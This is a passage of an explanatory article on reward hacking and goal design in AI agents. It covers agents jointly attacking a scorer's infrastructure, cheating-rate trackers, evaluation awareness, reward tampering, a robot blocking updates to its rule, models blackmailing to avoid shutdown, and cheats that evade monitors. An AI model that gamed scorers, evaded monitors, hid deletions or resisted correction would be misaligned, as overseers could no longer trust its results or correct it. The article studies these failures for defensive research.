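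As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, and the flag alone would have earned full marks. The agents therefore made their elaborate efforts because of a mistaken belief about the scorer. This is close to a naturally occurring version of the belief experiments, except that nobody ran a second group of agents with the opposite belief.

METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Each could have several.

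| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR's analysis labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. However, it didn't check the labels in detail, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

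OpenAI's report gives a simpler account, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's account has more published evidence, including the counts and many excerpts from the agents' reasoning. It also explains why agents would join when they were already confident their tasks were impossible, since there was no genuine solution for them to steal. But METR found the two motives hard to separate. Nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer, and most also wanted solutions or records. Both motives could serve the further goal of getting a passing score.

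According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and took no part in it, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

It's less clear whether the agents wanted a passing score for themselves or for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the others learn how the scorer worked. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero already. An agent would have had little reason to give up even a small chance unless it cared about the whole group's scores and not only its own.

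Another possibility is that the agents had learned to cooperate with each other. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this training led them to communicate by other routes as well. Many agents also had no clear plan for how the attack would help them and were looking for anything useful.

OpenAI's review of the training runs that contributed to the incident shows where the cheating could have come from. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over these runs. The trainers wanted a recreated library but rewarded matching output, much as the firm rewarded weight on a doormat.

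In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its products. The setting strongly affected how the models pursued whatever goals training had given them.

### What a low cheating rate means

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on safety tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

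| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent might have been trying to score well, or it might have been careless. A high cheating rate therefore doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward.

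A low average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. An agent that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score but would pose a different risk to users.

A low cheating rate may reflect a good guess about what the test rewards rather than a better goal, as with the o3 copy that kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Suppose a model would cheat in 20% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then cheat in only 1% of test runs (0.05 × 20%). This is a real possibility for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the best score, because its system card reports increased awareness of evaluation, though that doesn't prove the model would cheat elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which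 stops models from learning the answers in advance but not from noticing that they are in a test. A belief experiment would distinguish more directly between a good guess and a better goal.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it isn't disinterested. The company's *Latest News* page lists OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top seven places, among the users of its platform. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. None of this shows that the company favoured anyone, and open models from Nvidia, which developed 12 other safety tests with Gray Swan, were among the worst performers.

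## Choosing rewards and goals when designing an agent

A developer who catches an agent cheating can change what earns reward, how the agent compares its plans, what it learns about goals from other training, or which parts of the network a flawed reward can alter.

### What the reward depends on

The reward function is often only a few lines of code, but it has a large effect. Steven Byrnes points out that a program like AlphaZero would become superhuman at losing if it received +1 for a loss and −1 for a win. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise reward. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward much more than they study how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding. He wants reward-function design to become a research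 field of its own.

Byrnes expects a fairly simple reward function to be enough to make an agent capable, much as "Reward is enough" proposes. He worries that a capable agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody knows what the right function is, and he hopes to get clues from how the human brain produces compassion.

One of his examples suggests that a single overall reward may not be enough. A young songbird has to learn to sing and decide how long to practise instead of looking for food. Suppose part of its brain scores each song from 0 to 1, and looking for food is always worth 0.5.

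| Reward for singing | When its songs score 0.2 | When its songs score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The song's score | 0.2, so it looks for food and never improves | 0.9, so it goes on practising |
| 1 minus the song's score | 0.8, so it practises, but learns to sing worse | 0.1, so it looks for food |

Neither rule works alone. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain evolved to send different signals to its different parts. The part that controls the voice learns from the song's score, and the part that controls how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practice when the song is bad.

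He suggests something similar for an AI system that designs solar panels and also talks to its developers. If a single reward for better panels trained both abilities, the system might learn to manipulate the developers into helping with the panels. A separate reward for its words could depend only on how clearly and honestly it communicates.

Each extra signal is another rule to get right, though, and the signals have to stay in balance. Evolution could adjust that balance over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment. An engineer has fewer attempts, and her system may change its own environment.

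### Rewards for limited agents

A bird with enough foresight could manage with the song's score alone, because practising today leads to better songs and more reward later. The second signal makes up for a limitation of the bird. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg turned this idea into a general problem. As *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) explains it, the designer judges the agent by one reward, called extrinsic, and trains it on another, called intrinsic. She looks for

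the intrinsic reward r that maximises E[total extrinsic reward over the agent's lifetime, if it learns from r]

E is the average over the tasks the agent might face. The lifetime can include many attempts at a task, so a reward that makes the agent explore at first can still be the best choice.

A designer could use her own objective as the reward for a perfect agent. But *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) notes that an agent with limited reasoning does worse at the task if it tries to maximise the reward it observes, so the designer has to find a different reward.

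Suppose a robot's working day lasts 600 moves. A delivery takes 10 moves, a full battery lasts 100 moves and recharging takes 20. The firm cares only about parcels. If the robot can plan just 10 moves ahead, it always chooses another delivery over charging, and its battery dies after 10 parcels. The firm therefore adds a bonus of 5 points for plugging in when the battery is down to its last 20 moves. The robot now makes 8 deliveries, recharges and starts again.

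| How far the robot plans | Reward | Parcels in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 1 per parcel | 10 |
| 10 moves | 1 per parcel, plus the charging bonus | 48 |
| The whole day | 1 per parcel | 50 |
| The whole day | 1 per parcel, plus the charging bonus | Almost none |

The last row assumes that the depot has a device for emptying old batteries, and that a trip to it takes 15 moves. A robot that plans far enough ahead can earn 5 points every 35 moves, or about 14 per 100, by repeatedly emptying its battery, recharging and collecting the bonus. Working as intended earns 13 per 100 moves, from 8 parcels and one bonus.

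The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and a reward that works for the current agent can make a more capable successor behave badly. Some designers accept part of this risk. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) argues that a designer may want to change which policy is theoretically best if that makes a limited agent behave more as she wants.

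Potential-based shaping avoids the problem with the battery, because the robot would lose as much by emptying it as it gained by charging. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to bonuses that depend on arbitrary variables and shows how to convert any bonus into this form. But the guarantee covers only the best policies. It is less informative about how well a limited agent will do, even though the bonus was added to help such an agent.

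Designers also use general-purpose bonuses, such as a reward for encountering something surprising. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, notes that existing bonuses fail in characteristic ways. For example, an agent rewarded only for surprise might watch television static forever. The agenda adds that some bonuses could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

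### Judging plans by the present rule

An excellent reward function achieves little if the agent can replace it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent that maximises its observed reward has a reason to tamper. One remedy they examine is to have the agent score every imagined future by its current reward function, even if a different function would be in force by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Daniel Dewey, among others, had discussed versions of this idea before.

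Suppose the parcel robot can plan ahead and the box that holds its counter is open. The current rule gives one point for each heavy object that lands on the mat.

| Plan | What the counter will read | Score by the present rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Reset the counter to 100 | 100 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the counter's future reading resets the counter, while one that judges plans by its present rule delivers the parcel. The second robot may correctly predict that the counter would read 100 after a reset, but it doesn't use that number to compare plans.

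Everitt and colleagues analyse such agents with **causal influence diagrams**, which have arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from the agent's actions to its score. For the first robot, the counter and its future rule lie on such a path. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the remedies remove links from such paths. The result doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, which is a considerable advantage over a lock, since a more capable robot might be able to open it.

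This result is about design, and it applies only if the robot has a model of the world and a reward function it can apply to imagined futures. A language model trained by policy gradients doesn't normally use its reward function to choose what to write. Everitt and colleagues also set aside the possibility that training produces an agent with some other goal, so their analysis doesn't establish what goals such a language model has.

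The robot could also cheat by fooling the sensor, which they treat as a separate problem. If the robot scores the sensor readings it predicts, pressing the sensor with its gripper scores as well as making a delivery. To avoid this, it has to score what it predicts will be on the mat.

And if the present rule is wrong, the robot will follow it faithfully. A brick on the mat still scores 1. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest treating a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. During the parcel robot's training the mat was always beside the customer, so the rule is poor evidence about what to do when the mat turns up next door. The robot could consider both possible goals:

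| Action | If the firm meant the customer | If the firm meant the mat |
|---|---|---|
| Take the parcel to the customer | 1 | 0 |
| Take it to the neighbour's mat | 0 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A cautious robot asks when it is unsure which goal was intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of cautious planning can reduce side effects and reward hacking, though their methods are approximate and the robot must include the intended goal among the possibilities it considers. Byrnes doubts that these methods would work for agents like the ones he studies, partly because someone would have to find whatever corresponds to a person, or to human values, in the world model the agent learned for itself.

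An agent that evaluates future outcomes by its present rule can also resist correction. Suppose the firm plans to change the rule tonight so that robots leave parcels in the porch, where nobody will trip over them. The robot can make ten deliveries today and ten tomorrow, and blocking the update would take as long as one delivery. Porch deliveries score 0 under the present rule, so the robot would score higher by that rule if it blocked the update.

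| What the robot expects to do after an update | Score if it allows the update | Score if it blocks the update |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the new rule | 10 + 0 = 10 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Carry on following the present rule | 10 + 10 = 20 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

A robot that correctly predicts how it will behave after tomorrow's update blocks the update, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. The designer can avoid this by making the robot plan as though it will always follow its present rule, but then the robot is easy to correct only because it is wrong about its future behaviour. It might spend the afternoon before the update stacking parcels beside a mat that it will never use again.

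### Teaching goals directly

Developers of language models can try to teach the content of a goal through examples, explanations and rewards for particular traits. Anthropic and OpenAI published different versions of this approach within six weeks of each other in 2026.

Anthropic's version began after Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened mainly because its safety training consisted mostly of conversations and seldom covered acting with tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned from general text about how AIs behave, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

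Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and tested it on scenarios that invited blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
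| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI declined to misbehave in every example in the second and third rows, so a difference in actions can't explain the results. The reasoning appears to have mattered, as it did when Li and colleagues gave two models different reasons for the same cheese preferences. Here, the reasoning was the explanation in the model's answer, because the researchers had turned off its private reasoning.

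The advice examples look least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion. They still worked as well as a set 28 times larger. Their quality mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document that sets out its intended values.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks the researchers chose for that stage rewarded harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

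OpenAI put the content of goals into the reward instead. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined whether good behaviour could spread from one domain to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations about subjects such as medicine, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good answer. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit, and a good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

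These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing power. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were 3 declines.

A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues helps show whether the content of a reward matters. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Another model, trained on the traits only in conversations about health, avoided cheating in 40% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, compared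 with 13.6% for the ordinary model.

Some of the trait-trained model's improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers in the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered. It did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real use too, though the average gain there was only 3.6 points. Recognising artificial tests is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but it may explain some of it.

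Anthropic's approach assumes that a model can absorb a character and the reasons behind it from text, and will act on them in situations its training examples don't cover. OpenAI's approach assumes that good behaviour in many situations depends on a small number of shared traits, so rewarding those traits in some situations strengthens them in others. The two assumptions are compatible, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that nobody has compared the methods directly.

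Neither company has shown that its model holds the values for their own sake. A model that had learned which reasons and traits its graders like could get similar scores. Researchers could test for this by comparing two copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. The companies also haven't shown that the values survive long training that rewards cheating, when they would be most useful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

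Training an agent to avoid a known failure can also hide a broader one. After training on scenarios like those in the blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

### Limiting what a flawed reward teaches

A penalty for cheating applies only to the cheating that a program or another model detects, so training can favour cheats that go undetected. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average and two different cheats each earn 1. If a monitor detects only the first cheat and deducts a point for it, the first cheat earns 0 and the second still earns 1, so training favours the second.

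Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this effect in the language model Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value, using each number once. It also had to return the code that tested its answer, and it earned the reward if the answer passed. It could cheat by returning a test that any answer would pass, or by deleting the check that each number appeared only once. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

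When penalized, the model stopped using the cheat that the monitor detected but learned to delete the check in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

Their alternative is called GRAFT. It leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the network may learn from each attempt:

1. Freeze the original network and add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
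2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, update only the forget set, twice as strongly as usual. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the retain set alone on other tasks, ideally ones where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, delete the forget set.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and its solve rate on a version of the task that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the larger drop in cheating depended on confining the updates.

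This also prevented the cheat that the monitor couldn't detect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the detectable cheat already earned the full model the maximum reward, which left no incentive to find another. This resembles blocking in rats. They also propose that the forget set makes undetected cheats less surprising, or that it absorbs most of the learning from them, but they have little evidence for either mechanism.

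GRAFT fits the view of reward held by Alex Turner, a researcher who advised the project, because it controls where reward can change the network. Instructions that permit cheating have a similar purpose, but in this experiment they reduced cheating without eliminating it.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming attempts, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheats. When they later told the model to cheat, it did so in none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model cheated in about 30%. This result has a drawback, since the model was ignoring an instruction. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating and the comparison was unclear. Each result came from a single training run.

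GRAFT can fail if the model learns to cheat every time, because there are then no honest attempts to learn from. The model may also store useful skills in the forget set and lose them when the set is deleted. If the cheats that the monitor detects have little in common with the ones it misses, the missed ones may remain. Deciding which updates to confine is also difficult. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do this without a monitor, using differences in the network's activity between cheating and clean solutions, but those differences were not precise enough.

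Nobody has yet used GRAFT in reinforcement learning on a model larger than 8 billion parameters, or on tasks that take more than one turn. The monitors in the GRAFT experiments were simple rules with known blind spots. The researchers also chose tasks where penalties backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in a company's training.

### A checklist for the parcel robot

The firm can tell its three possible robots apart with a single test in which it moves the mat to the neighbour's door and opens the box that holds the counter. The robot that cares about the customer goes to the customer, the one that cares about the mat goes next door, and the one that cares about the counter goes to the box.

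1. **Check its abilities first.** A robot that can't work the counter will leave it alone whatever it wants, so the firm should first confirm that the robot knows how.
2. **Switch off learning.** Otherwise the robot that finds the counter will learn to use it during the test.
3. **Repeat the test** with several robots from separate training runs.
4. **Match the remedy to the failure.** The table includes some failures that the combined test can't reveal.

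| Failure | How to detect it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the mat | Move the mat next door | Reward a confirmed delivery to the customer, and vary the mat's position in training |
| It delivers bricks | Leave a brick nearer than the parcel | Make the reward depend on the parcel's label as well as its weight |
| It works the counter | Open the box | Keep the box locked, and if the robot plans ahead, have it score plans by the present rule |
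| It blocks changes to its rule | Announce a harmless update and give it a chance to interfere | Have it treat the rule as uncertain evidence of what the firm wants |
| It lets its battery run flat | Watch it for a whole day | Add a potential-based bonus for charging |
| It cheats where the monitor can't see | Inspect some deliveries by hand, and keep the results out of the reward | Use the monitor to confine updates, as in GRAFT, instead of penalising |
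| It behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward that | Give two copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards | Improve the training examples and reasons, then repeat the test with new beliefs |

Each remedy has drawbacks. For example, if the reward requires the customer's confirmation, a robot might learn to collect signatures without delivering the parcels. The present-rule design doesn't help a robot that has only learned preferences, and the firm might be better off buying a stronger lock.

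The firm also needs a new test after it retrains the robot. If the firm moved the mat next door during training, passing the same test may show only that the robot has learned to handle mats next door. For the new test, the firm could remove the mat and have the customer wait at the back gate.
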